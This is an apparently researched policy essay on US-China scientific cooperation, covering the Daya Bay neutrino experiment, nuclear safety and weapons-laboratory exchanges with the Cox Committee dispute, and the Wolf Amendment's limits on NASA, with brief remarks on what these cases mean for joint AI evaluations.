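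China built the collider between 1984 and 1988 and later upgraded it. By 2006 the United States had begun to benefit too. The joint committee expected two big American colliders to close by the end of the decade, leaving Beijing as one of the few places where young physicists could do this kind of work, according to IHEP's *XXVIIth Meeting of PRC/U.S. Joint Committee on High Energy Physics*. The committee looked for ways to tell American physicists about the opportunity.

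### What Daya Bay measured

Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. They come in three kinds and change from one kind to another as they travel, a process called oscillation. Three numbers, the mixing angles, determine how strongly the kinds mix. By the early 2000s physicists had measured two of them. For the smallest, θ₁₃, they had only an upper limit from CHOOZ, an experiment in France. If θ₁₃ had been zero, oscillations could not have shown whether neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently, a difference that may help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

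The idea for the experiment came from scientists rather than officials. Yifang Wang of IHEP described its origins in *Interview of Yifang Wang* (Zierler 2020), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics. He had hoped to detect a beam of neutrinos sent through the earth from Japan, but Japanese physicists were struggling to fund their own experiment. He then teamed up with Kam-Biu Luk of Berkeley, a colleague from an earlier neutrino project, to use neutrinos from a nuclear plant instead.

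Reactors emit huge numbers of electron antineutrinos, the antimatter version of one of the three kinds. The Daya Bay detectors could register only that kind, so any that had changed on the way would appear to be missing. Over short distances the missing share is approximately

sin²2θ₁₃ × sin²(1.267 × Δm² × L ÷ E)

where L is the distance in metres, E is the antineutrino's energy in millions of electronvolts, and Δm² is a difference between squared neutrino masses, which other experiments had already measured. The first factor sets the size of the effect, and the second makes it rise and fall with distance. At a typical energy of 4, and with the value of θ₁₃ that the team eventually found, about 1% of the antineutrinos would be missing 470 metres from the reactors and about 8% at 1,648 metres.

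### Why the detectors sat near and far

With only one detector, at the far site, the result would have been open to doubt. Physicists would have had to compare its count with a calculation of what the reactors emit, which was uncertain by about 3%, and the share of antineutrinos that a detector catches was uncertain by about 2%. Those errors are large next to the effect they found, which was 6% averaged over all energies.

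The team built identical detectors and put some close to the reactors and some far away. *Observation of electron-antineutrino disappearance at Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2012) describes the first arrangement, with three detectors in two near halls and three in a far hall, all underground to block cosmic rays. The near detectors measured the antineutrinos the reactors emitted, and the far ones measured how many arrived. Comparing the two cancelled out any error the detectors shared. This left a very small error from the reactors and a difference of about 0.2% between detectors, which the team checked by running two of them side by side.

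Each detector held 20 tonnes of a liquid that glows when particles disturb it, with a little gadolinium mixed in. When an antineutrino strikes a proton in the liquid, it produces a neutron and a positron, and the positron causes an immediate flash. A gadolinium nucleus captures the neutron, usually within 200 millionths of a second, causing a second flash of known energy. Few other events produce the same pair of flashes. A near detector recorded 500 to 700 pairs a day and a far one about 70.

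### Blinding and separate analyses

Even with good detectors, the analysts had to decide how long to ignore a detector after a cosmic ray passed through, which energies to accept, and how to correct for events that only looked like antineutrinos. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could have biased each choice slightly toward it, perhaps without noticing.

The team therefore kept the analysts from seeing the exact distances, the record of each reactor's power, and the mass of liquid in each detector. Without these, the analysts could not calculate how many antineutrinos the far hall should have detected, so they could not steer the analysis towards a particular value of θ₁₃. The team revealed the numbers only after freezing the analyses. A separate analysis, using different methods for reconstructing energy and rejecting cosmic rays, gave statistically consistent performance.

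Blinding cannot catch an error that is already in the data. The Chinese state company that operated the plant supplied the reactor power figures, and the American physicists could not have audited its control room. They had a partial check, though, because the near detectors would have counted too many or too few antineutrinos if the power figures had been badly wrong.

### The result in 2012 and the final one

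The team took its first data from December 24, 2011 to February 17, 2012. The far hall detected 6.0% fewer antineutrinos than the near halls predicted, with about 600 missing out of roughly 10,500. An and colleagues reported sin²2θ₁₃ = 0.092, with an uncertainty of 0.016 from the limited number of events and 0.005 from the instruments and analysis. The result was 5.2 standard deviations from zero, so the odds of getting it by chance were well under one in a million.

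The experiment ran until December 2020, with eight detectors for much of that time. *Measurement of electron antineutrino oscillation based on 1230 days of operation* (2016) gave an interim value. *Precision measurement of reactor antineutrino oscillation at kilometer-scale baselines by Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2022) used all the events in which gadolinium captured the neutron. Several groups within the collaboration cross-checked that analysis, and the other statistical methods they tried changed the result by less than 0.2 standard deviations. *Measurement of Electron Antineutrino Oscillation Amplitude and Frequency via Neutron Capture* (Daya Bay Collaboration, 2024) added events in which hydrogen captured the neutron. In the table, the uncertainties for 2012 and 2016 combine the two published kinds of error.

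| Year | Data | sin²2θ₁₃ | Uncertainty as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 55 days | 0.092 ± 0.017 | 18% |
| 2016 | 1,230 days | 0.0841 ± 0.0033 | 4% |
| 2022 | 3,158 days | 0.0851 ± 0.0024 | 2.8% |
| 2024 | The 2022 result plus hydrogen events from 1,958 days | 0.0833 ± 0.0022 | 2.6% |

The final value corresponds to an angle of about 8.4 degrees. The hydrogen events alone gave a lower figure, 0.0759, about 1.7 standard deviations below the gadolinium one. A gap of that size is not alarming. Because the two samples are almost independent, comparing them is a better test than analyzing the same events twice. Results from reactor experiments in South Korea and France also agree with Daya Bay's.

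### Money, authors and data

The American side was an Energy Department project managed by a national laboratory. Wang found this much more bureaucratic than the Chinese system, in which IHEP ran the work itself. Two Chinese engineering firms built the underground halls. The funders included the Chinese science ministry, the US Energy Department, both countries' national science foundations, the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen, and the power company. The 2012 and 2022 papers list the funders but not their shares.

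The 2012 paper lists its authors alphabetically under the name of the whole collaboration, regardless of what they built or paid for. Of the 38 institutions listed, 16 were American, 15 were in mainland China, two were in Hong Kong, and the rest were in Taiwan, Russia and the Czech Republic. Universities in Taiwan and mainland China thus signed the same paper, although their governments could rarely have signed a joint document.

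Physicists outside the collaboration can now check the result too. IHEP (2025) describes the full release of the 5.55 million gadolinium events, with code that reads them and reproduces the published measurement. The code matters because stored data are of little use to outsiders without software and computers that can process them, as the team behind BABAR, an older experiment at SLAC, reports in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2026).

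### Why trust was cheap

θ₁₃ had no commercial or military use. Neither government gained an advantage by learning it first, beyond some prestige, which the collaboration shared. In 2015 Daya Bay was one of five neutrino experiments to share the Breakthrough Prize. Wang thinks basic science is "not so sensitive", so people should accept cooperation on it even when politics are difficult. Some security concerns remained, however. The 2022 paper has one author from the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, and American research security officials now treat that affiliation as a warning sign.

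The detectors also helped, because they changed little for years after installation and both sides analysed the same events. An American group that doubted a Chinese group's answer could have repeated the calculation instead of arguing about motives.

Joint testing of AI models would lack most of these advantages. The value of θ₁₃ is the same in every country and every year, while a company may replace its model within months, making the old measurements obsolete. The owner of the Daya Bay reactors lost nothing when physicists counted antineutrinos outside them, whereas a bad safety score could drive away an AI developer's customers or bring in regulators. Hiding key numbers until the analysis is frozen would still be useful, because in any field it guards against analysis choices that favor the result researchers want.

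### The committee since 2017 and JUNO

The joint committee has probably stopped meeting. Its last meeting with a public report took place in Beijing in December 2017. Daya Bay was on the agenda, and the two sides planned to meet next at Fermilab, near Chicago, in November 2018, according to IHEP's *Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the PRC-US Joint Committee for Cooperation* (2017). That meeting may have gone ahead, but in May 2025 the institute's calendar page, *Meetings of PRC-US Joint Committee on High Energy Physics*, listed five past events and no upcoming ones.

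In its public register of agreements, the U.S. Department of Energy lists the 1979 accord as expired but a later protocol with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which covers particle physics, as active. American and Chinese physicists therefore still seem to have an official framework, though there is little sign that their governments use it.

Daya Bay's successor is the Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), also in Guangdong. Its single detector holds 20,000 tonnes of liquid and is mainly meant to determine whether the third type of neutrino mass is heavier or lighter than the other two. In 2017 the Daya Bay team gave up one of its eight detectors to test liquid for JUNO. The US Energy Department did not take on a share of JUNO like the one it had in Daya Bay, and has concentrated on DUNE, a large neutrino experiment in the United States. A few American university groups joined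 JUNO on a much smaller scale. The department's decision was partly a choice between scientific projects, so politics does not fully explain it.

Politics has clearly affected fusion research, a neighbouring field. In October 2025 American scientists stayed away from the main international fusion conference, in Chengdu, after the Energy Department discouraged them from attending, according to The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Take Split Approach to Fusion* (2026).

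China made JUNO work without a large American share. Wang said in 2020 that 77 institutions had joined, more than half of them from outside China. The detector began taking data in August 2025. Xinhua's *China's JUNO team releases first physics result about neutrino in Nature* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the team had used only 59 days of data to measure two other oscillation parameters 1.6 times as precisely as all earlier experiments combined.

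## Nuclear safety and the exchanges between weapons laboratories

Nuclear engineering can produce electricity or bombs, whereas the neutrino parameter θ₁₃ can't be used to build anything. Since the early 1980s, American and Chinese specialists have tried to share how to keep nuclear technology safe without sharing how to build it.

The United States and China have cooperated on nuclear matters through two channels with different legal footings. Their nuclear regulators have worked together on reactor safety under a protocol to the 1979 agreement. Their weapons laboratories ran an exchange in the 1990s based only on letters between officials and laboratory directors, without an agreement between the governments. The exchange collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

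### Reactor safety and the Westinghouse sale

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American power plants. Its protocol with China dates from 1981, when China had no nuclear power plant and no separate nuclear safety regulator. The two countries signed a separate agreement on nuclear trade in 1985, but it took effect only in March 1998, because Congress first required the president to certify China's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2007). For 17 years, then, the regulators could talk about safety but American companies could not sell reactors to China, which bought its first large foreign reactors, at Daya Bay, from France.

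The protocol mattered much more after December 16, 2006, when China chose the American company Westinghouse to supply four reactors. World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse chosen by China* put the price at about $8 billion, including technology transfer. Most older reactors need pumps, and therefore electricity, to cool the fuel after an accident. Westinghouse's AP1000 stores water above the reactor and relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool the fuel for about three days. Nobody had built one, and only the NRC had reviewed the design in full. The day after the announcement, the Chinese regulator asked the NRC for help.

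It wanted a great deal. NRC's *Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000* (2007) lists advice on the safety review, joint inspections of factories, seminars in China, and three to six months of on-the-job training in the United States for selected Chinese staff. The NRC's staff weighed each request by what the United States would gain and what it might give away:

- **Public documents.** The NRC would hand over its rules, guidance and safety evaluations. This brought no benefit, but it also cost nothing, because the staff were already compiling them.
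- **Trade secrets.** The Chinese would have to ask Westinghouse.
- **Advice on the design.** The staff expected little from rereading questions they had already settled, but hoped to learn from new ones.
- **Factory inspections.** The staff expected to gain most here. American inspectors would see the first AP1000 parts long before any American plant needed them.
- **Computer codes.** These programs simulate how water, steam and fuel behave when a pipe breaks or a core melts. The staff asked the executive branch to review Chinese access to them.

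The codes also raised a legal problem. Foreign regulators normally sign binding terms and contribute money or analysis before they join the NRC's code programmes, and the 1981 wording was too loose to meet those requirements. The two sides found a way to share some of the codes, since by about 2010 NRC staff were training Chinese regulators to use them.

The regulators signed a non-binding memorandum in May 2007. NRC's *Memorandum of Further Cooperation*, which is expressly based on the protocol and the 1979 agreement, added an exchange of inspectors in 2010, with each agency paying its own costs. Slides published by Brookings (2012) describe Chinese staff working in NRC offices and NRC staff working at the Sanmen construction site, south of Shanghai. According to the slides, China's review of the design "relies on the work done by the NRC". This saved the Chinese regulator years of effort,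 but a regulator that relies on another's analysis can inherit its mistakes. The Daya Bay physicists had guarded against this by running separate analyses.

The NRC got an early look at the AP1000 because the first one entered service at Sanmen in 2018, five years before the first American unit, in Georgia.

Chinese companies also learned to build such reactors, but mainly because Westinghouse had sold them the technology. Members of a congressional advisory commission saw little military value in civilian reactors and worried more about how early the transfer would come, according to *On the Westinghouse AP 1000 Sale to China*. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking into Westinghouse and stealing the designs for the plant's pipes. Neither the sale nor the alleged theft went through the regulators, who signed their protocol again in August and September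 2018, according to the State Department's *Atomic energy* (2018).

### How the weapons scientists came to work together

American and Chinese weapons scientists started visiting each other around 1980, when both governments saw the Soviet Union as the main threat. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What they learned about the site's rock and tunnel depths later helped the United States estimate the power of China's bombs more precisely. The contacts ended after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

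Five years later Washington had new reasons to talk. It wanted China to join a treaty banning nuclear tests, and it suspected Chinese organisations of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. China also had few scientists with experience of arms control, because it had stayed out of most of the negotiations between Washington and Moscow. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to connect its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, with their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

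Prindle (1998), who managed the work for Sandia, describes the programme in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Unlike a similar programme with Russia, it sent no money abroad. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

### What they did

The largest project was a model storeroom for nuclear material, which the two sides opened near Beijing in July 1998. A thief who works in a nuclear plant might take a few grams at a time, so besides posting guards at the gate, managers need to know who entered a room and whether the amount of material inside has changed. Plutonium gives off neutrons in small bursts, which an instrument can count to estimate how much plutonium a sealed container holds. Uranium emits far fewer neutrons, so the instrument first fires neutrons at it and counts the response. The Chinese provided the room,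 the nuclear material and the counters. The Americans provided sensors, software for tracking the inventory, and a computer that showed alarms and entries. The two sides wrote a guide together in English and Chinese.

In August 1997 scientists from Sandia and Los Alamos explained at a workshop how American weapons experts help officials decide which exports to restrict. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in the country's southwest, to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, although it must have drafted them well before. The American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

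The Chinese turned down one seemingly harmless proposal. In 1996 the Americans suggested that the two countries jointly analyse seismic signals from mine blasts, so that monitors of the test ban would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the data would help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, because the same explosion produces a stronger or weaker signal depending on the rock. Anyone who learns how the rock carries the waves can use old recordings to better estimate the power of past Chinese tests.

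The Americans took precautions of their own. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part in the exchanges, describes them in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford (Johnston, Panofsky et al., 1999). Officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved every topic in advance. Counterintelligence officers checked the Chinese visitors and questioned Americans returning from China. Visitors could not enter classified areas, except for the director's office, which protocol required them to visit. American delegations to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

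### The Cox Committee's accusations

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. That October its staff learned of a suspected leak from the weapons laboratories. The committee finished a classified report in January 1999, and a public version followed on May 25.

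The committee accused China of stealing information on seven American warheads. The most important was the W-88, a compact design that American submarines carry. Between 1992 and 1996, China tested what seemed to be smaller warheads. In 1995, someone approached the CIA with a secret Chinese document containing design details of the W-88. The committee also argued that China could not have made such progress alone, because it had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States.

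The committee objected that even if the official talks kept to safe topics, the laboratory exchanges let Chinese intelligence meet American weapons experts, learn who knew what, and collect small pieces of information over dinner. It described an American scientist whose Chinese hosts pressed for help with a weapons problem during an exchange visit. The scientist offered only an analogy, but saw that the hosts had understood it and realised that even this had revealed too much. Another scientist, Peter Lee, pleaded guilty in 1997 to telling Chinese colleagues in 1985 how lasers can set off tiny fusion explosions, which are useful for studying nuclear weapons.

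The complaint about security had independent support. The Energy Department's own counterintelligence chief wrote in November 1998 that its programme fell below minimal standards. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that Chinese scientists had obtained sensitive information during approved visits to the laboratories, according to the Wisconsin Project (2017), an American group that tracks the spread of weapons.

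In response, a presidential board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration to run the weapons laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. He spent nine months in jail before the case collapsed in 2000, and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data.

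China made the first moves to stop the exchange. By February 1999 the committee's main conclusions were public, and the Northwest Institute, which had been about to join the programme, told the Americans that work on the test ban would have to wait. Another Chinese institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's chief arms control diplomat, cancelled a trip to Sandia because the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame feelings further. In June *What Are the Coxs Exerting Themselves After?* (1999), published in the People's Daily, called the report a textbook example of Cold War thinking. By then American bombs had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the exchange would have been hard to sustain in any case.

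### What the critics answered

John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, was among the critics. He wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the record on the W-88 was much thinner than the rest because the committee had time for only two hearings on the subject. Of roughly 900 public pages, 35 dealt with nuclear weapons.

Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who had supported the Beijing collider, wrote the most detailed reply to the charge of nuclear theft, in the Stanford assessment. The 1995 document might show that secrets had leaked, but not from where, and the CIA had concluded that Chinese intelligence sent the person who delivered it. An intelligence review under Admiral David Jeremiah could not determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from open publications or its own work. Panofsky also doubted that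 stolen data would let China deploy a new warhead without testing it, and China had stopped testing in 1996. He also found that the committee's notes on warhead theft mistakenly cited a 1998 meeting between China's premier and the joint committee on particle physics. Panofsky had attended that meeting, which was about funding for basic research.

American analysts accepted that the Chinese document contained real information about warhead designs, so some theft probably took place. The public evidence does not show how much the information helped China.

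The critics have the better case on the exchange programme. The committee published no example of a secret that China obtained through it. Peter Lee's 1985 disclosure came a decade before the programme began, and the committee gave no date for the analogy, which may also date from the 1980s. Di Capua went further, writing that the exchanges never came close to information useful for China's weapons. However, he was defending his own work, and the committee said its classified report contained more examples.

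In 2006 the State Department gave Congress a more favorable review of cooperation in general. It reported finding no direct evidence that work under the 1979 agreement had helped China's military, and it counted safer Chinese power plants among the benefits to the United States. It added that the Cox Committee had not listed scientific cooperation among China's ways of acquiring military technology. The list in the committee's first chapter does omit it, but the second chapter, on warheads, includes extensive contact with American laboratory scientists among China's methods. The intelligence agencies' assessment for the 2006 review stayed in a classified annex.

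### What the governments rebuilt

The two governments later returned to the subject of the 1998 storeroom but did not revive the link between the weapons designers. They worked largely through a 1998 accord on peaceful nuclear technology between the Energy Department and China's planning commission. In January 2011 they agreed on a centre in the port of Qinhuangdao to train people to detect smuggled radioactive material, according to *A Visit from China*, a post on the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes.

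The two countries also paid jointly for a larger nuclear security centre on the outskirts of Beijing, which opened in March 2016. It trains guards and inspectors and tests their equipment. In 2017 and 2018, American and Chinese specialists worked together in Ghana and Nigeria, where China had supplied small research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium. They helped to replace the uranium with fuel that is no use for a bomb, and the old fuel went back to China.

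Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported arguments about whether to restart the weapons laboratories' exchange, which was still undecided. Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist, wanted to begin with less sensitive subjects and perhaps move on to visits at selected sites. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Asian security, thought that his proposals favoured China and that Americans needed a better account of what they would gain. She also said that the Chinese were more reluctant than the Americans and had earlier demanded an official apology for the Cox report.

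### Where safety knowledge gave something away

The rule of sharing safety but not capability worked well for storeroom security, because locks, alarms and neutron counters do not make a better bomb and a demonstration room does not reveal where a country keeps its real stocks.

It worked less well for real sites. Zhang had suggested that Chinese specialists watch exercises in which mock attackers test the guards at American civilian nuclear plants. Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that the exchanges could become a "Trojan Horse", because they would show China how the United States protects its facilities. He was right on this point, because a description of how guards respond to an attack also shows how to get past them. A better rule is to share general methods and keep the details of particular sites secret.

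The mine blasts were harder still, because the data monitors needed to enforce the test ban could also have helped intelligence analysts measure China's weapons. No wording could have separated the two uses, so the Chinese institute refused. Reactor codes have a similar problem, since a program that checks whether a design is safe also helps an engineer improve it. AI evaluations may have the same problem if a test for a dangerous ability shows others how to produce it.

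People were the hardest to control, because officials could approve a topic but not every remark at a banquet. This is the strongest part of the committee's argument. Di Capua's precautions reduced the risk but did not remove it. Ending official exchanges would not have removed it either, because scientists also meet at conferences and give private lectures. Peter Lee also admitted that he described secret research on detecting submarines in a 1997 talk in Beijing, while he was working for a defence contractor.

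Safety work stayed separate from capability work only when specialists decided what to share one topic at a time and either side could refuse. This process was slow, and it gave the programme no political protection. Suspicion about the laboratories as a whole was enough to stop the work, so the committee did not have to show that the storeroom had leaked anything.

The reactor regulators' cooperation survived the same crisis, and they renewed their protocol in 2004. Working under the 1979 agreement may have helped, but the subject of their work probably mattered more. They exchanged mostly public documents and stayed away from the weapons laboratories, and after 2006 an American company had reactors to sell.

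## Space: the ban Congress placed on NASA

No law prevented the reactor regulators from renewing their protocol, but in April 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China. Most people call the ban the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who wrote it. It nearly ended cooperation on space, one of the fields named in the 1979 agreement, but left a narrow exception that NASA has used fewer than 50 times.

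### Cooperation before the ban

The first plans were commercial. In 1978 American and Chinese officials agreed that China would buy a communications satellite for NASA to launch, and a ground station to receive pictures from NASA's Landsat satellites. China dropped the satellite to save money, but the ground station opened in Beijing in 1986.

From 1990, Chinese rockets also launched American-made commercial satellites. When some of those launches failed, engineers from the American manufacturers helped find out why. Congress put satellites under the same export rules as weapons in 1998, and the Cox Committee concluded the next year that the engineers' advice could also have improved Chinese missiles.

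In November 2009 President Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, agreed to explore cooperation in human spaceflight. Representative John Culberson, a Texas Republican, wrote to Obama to oppose it, but NASA's head, Charles Bolden, went to Beijing in October 2010 to see what might be possible. He met Wolf after returning. By Bolden's account in Verdict, the result was a budget cut for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the ban on NASA.

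### What the law forbids

The 2011 text barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to work "bilaterally in any way with China" or with Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law authorized the specific activity. It also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Because the ban applies only to one year's funding, Congress has had to repeat it in each year's spending law, and has done so under both parties. It could lapse in any year, but a member who wants to remove it must start a dispute over China within a bill that has to pass.

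The director of the science office is the American co-chair of the Joint Commission. In May 2011, weeks after the ban began, the office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials in Washington. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a spending law to control the president's diplomacy, but Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the science office had broken the law. The commission has met since then, but its meetings now fall under the ban or the exception to it.

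The key word in the ban's text is "bilaterally". The table gives NASA's public guidance for the researchers it funds, as set out in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), a House Select Committee on China report that criticizes how NASA enforces the ban.

| Activity | Can NASA money support it without an exception? |
|---|---|
| A paper whose authors all work in the United States or China | No |
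| The same paper with an author from a third country | Possibly |
| A joint project in which no money changes hands | No |
| Travel to a large international conference in China | Generally yes |
| Use of published Chinese data | Yes |
| An agreement with a Chinese organisation to obtain data | No |
| Work by a Chinese citizen with no ties to a Chinese institution | Yes |

A month after the ban began, a space shuttle took a particle detector with a Chinese-built magnet to the International Space Station. Institutes from more than a dozen countries had built the detector, so the project was multilateral. NASA staff sometimes read the law too broadly. In 2013 the agency's Ames Research Center in California barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets around other stars, and some American astronomers boycotted the meeting. Wolf wrote to Bolden that the law did not cover such an event,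 and NASA reversed the decision.

### How an exception works

The 2011 text had no exception short of a new law. Congress later added one, and the current version is in the Congressional Record (2026). NASA or the science office must first consult the FBI. It must then certify that the activity will "pose no risk" of passing China technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights abuses. At least 30 days beforehand it must send the certification to the FBI and to the committees of Congress that control its budget, with the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and date. (In 2023 and 2024 some members of Congress wanted similar notice for the whole 1979 agreement.)

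Under the text of the law, NASA itself makes the certification, the FBI only advises, and the committees are notified but do not vote. The committees still have great influence because they write NASA's budget. People often describe the procedure as stricter than this. SpaceNews reported that researchers need permission from Congress and a certification from the FBI, and Wolf's foreword to the committee's report also says the FBI certifies.

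The certification is hard to give because it requires "no risk", which is much stricter than "low risk", and the official who signs it takes the blame if something goes wrong. A similar test would be very hard to meet for joint AI evaluations, because almost any useful result reveals something about a model or about how to test one. The 30-day requirement would also rule out an unplanned meeting after an AI incident, although an agency could probably certify a standing channel in advance.

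### The Chang'e-4 landing

On January 3, 2019, China's Chang'e-4 became the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon. NASA scientists wanted to know what a lander's exhaust does to the Moon's surface and its extremely thin atmosphere. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter was already circling the Moon with an ultraviolet instrument that could detect traces of gas.

NASA and the China National Space Administration discussed the idea in the month before the landing, according to a NASA statement reprinted by Go Taikonauts (2019). China supplied the time and coordinates of the landing, and NASA shared information from its orbiter. The orbiter was in the wrong place for the landing, passed near the site about 40 minutes afterward and found no trace of gas. It photographed the lander on January 30. The agencies agreed to present any significant findings to a United Nations committee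 in Vienna. Scientific American's *Farside Politics* reports that NASA said it had made the required certification to Congress.

Few cases could be easier, since China gave away little by disclosing where and when it had landed, and NASA publishes the orbiter's data anyway. John Logsdon, a historian of space policy, called the exchange "a one-time, ad hoc thing".

Later that year The Space Review reported a debate in which a defender of the ban asked whether consulting the FBI and notifying Congress amounted to a prohibition. Brian Weeden, a space policy specialist, agreed that the law allows cooperation but answered that "the effect of it has been to prohibit it". The low number of certifications supports Weeden's view. There have been fewer than 50 since 2011, about three a year, and they include conferences and meetings as well as research.

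### The Chang'e-5 samples

In December 2020 Chang'e-5 brought back 1.7 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, the first new samples in more than 40 years. China opened them to foreign applicants in November 2023. That month NASA's head, Bill Nelson, certified to Congress that NASA intended to let researchers it funds apply. The space journalist Leonard David reported that Lori Glaze, NASA's planetary science director, later told a meeting about the certification. Nelson otherwise supported the ban.

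NASA had its exception and then tried to negotiate a loan agreement with the Chinese agency. The talks failed, and the ban on using NASA money for this work came back into force, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*.

In April 2025 China nevertheless included two American institutions, Brown University and Stony Brook University in New York, among the seven institutions in six countries that would receive its moon samples, Science (2025) reported. Timothy Glotch, the Stony Brook geologist who will study one of the samples, told David that the university was paying for the travel and the analysis. In the other countries, government funding bodies are paying for the work, according to *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners*. Ryan Zeigler, who looks after NASA's Apollo samples, applied but was not selected,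 according to Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #223*.

The ban therefore changed who paid for the American research but did not stop it. Glotch's team could continue because the samples were tiny (a British scientist borrowed 60 milligrams) and a university could afford to analyse them. A project that needed a NASA spacecraft could not have avoided the ban this way.

The restrictions also keep Chinese researchers from studying NASA's own Moon samples. When Chang'e-6 returned in June 2024 with the first material from the far side, Bian Zhigang, a senior Chinese space official, said the obstacle to cooperation came from the Wolf Amendment, according to ABC News' *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples*. His account leaves out the loan talks that failed after Washington had lifted the obstacle for Chang'e-5.

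### The text in 2026 and its enforcement

The present ban is Section 526 of the spending law for fiscal 2026, which passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15 in January 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Its core sentence is the same as in 2011. A stopgap law now funds the agencies at 2026 levels until December 11, 2026, and stopgaps normally keep the earlier law's conditions. Section 532 of the 2026 law requires NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department to report to Congress every quarter on official travel to China. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff may work with Chinese counterparts without a certification, but their official trips to China must be reported to Congress.

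Enforcement of the ban has changed more than its wording. For years NASA relied on universities to certify that their projects involved no Chinese partners, and it rarely checked. In February 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked NASA about a grant to Arizona State University and Stanford. NASA's review found that several certifications appeared to be false. A researcher on the project had an undisclosed post at an institute under the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the weapons organisation that was the main partner in the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. NASA has since set up a research security office. According to Northwestern University, NASA will not pay the next instalment of a grant if the project still involves people affiliated with Chinese institutions.

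### The supporters' evidence

Wolf gives two reasons for the ban, human rights and the loss of technology. He thinks American taxpayers should not support a government that abuses its people, whether or not the ban changes that government's behaviour. The House Select Committee on China tried to document the loss of technology. Its staff searched ten years of publications and found more than 2,000 that linked NASA support with Chinese co-authors. Some had only used NASA's public data, but the committee counted hundreds as possible violations. Some of the Chinese authors worked at universities and laboratories that do military research.

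This is good evidence that many researchers ignored the ban or did not understand it, but weaker evidence that China gained technology, because anyone can read a published paper. The committee replies that people who work together on a paper also share unpublished know-how. That is plausible, and officials had the same trouble controlling conversation in the weapons laboratories' exchanges.

The committee's most concrete case concerns the University of Delaware, which in December 2024 settled allegations that it had failed to disclose a professor's Chinese government ties on a NASA grant. The professor had also been the scientific lead on a small Chinese radar satellite. The work on the grant and the satellite seems to have overlapped, but the committee says only that this "raises questions" about whether the American work helped the Chinese satellite.

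### The critics' evidence

China was planning a space station long before the ban, though critics often blame the ban for it. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) does so in its headline. China approved a programme leading to a station in 1992 and launched its first test module in September 2011, five months after the ban, so it must have built the module earlier. It had not been a partner in the international station before 2011 either. The ban may have strengthened China's wish to be independent, as an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019, but that is hard to test.

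The claim that China gained other partners is partly right. European and French instruments flew on Chang'e-6, Russia joined China's plans for a lunar base, and Pakistan agreed in 2025 to send an astronaut to the Chinese station. But the European Space Agency's main agreement with China dates from 2005, before the Wolf Amendment. In 2023 the agency said it no longer planned to send astronauts to the station, though the amendment does not apply to it.

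The stronger criticism is that the ban puts American scientists at a disadvantage, since they have had to find private money to study samples that their foreign colleagues study with public money. The loss could grow when the International Space Station retires, which is due around 2030. If no commercial replacement is ready, China's Tiangong would be the only permanently crewed laboratory in orbit, and NASA could not arrange directly with China to use it without a new law or a certification that the arrangement posed no risk.

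### A proposal for every agency

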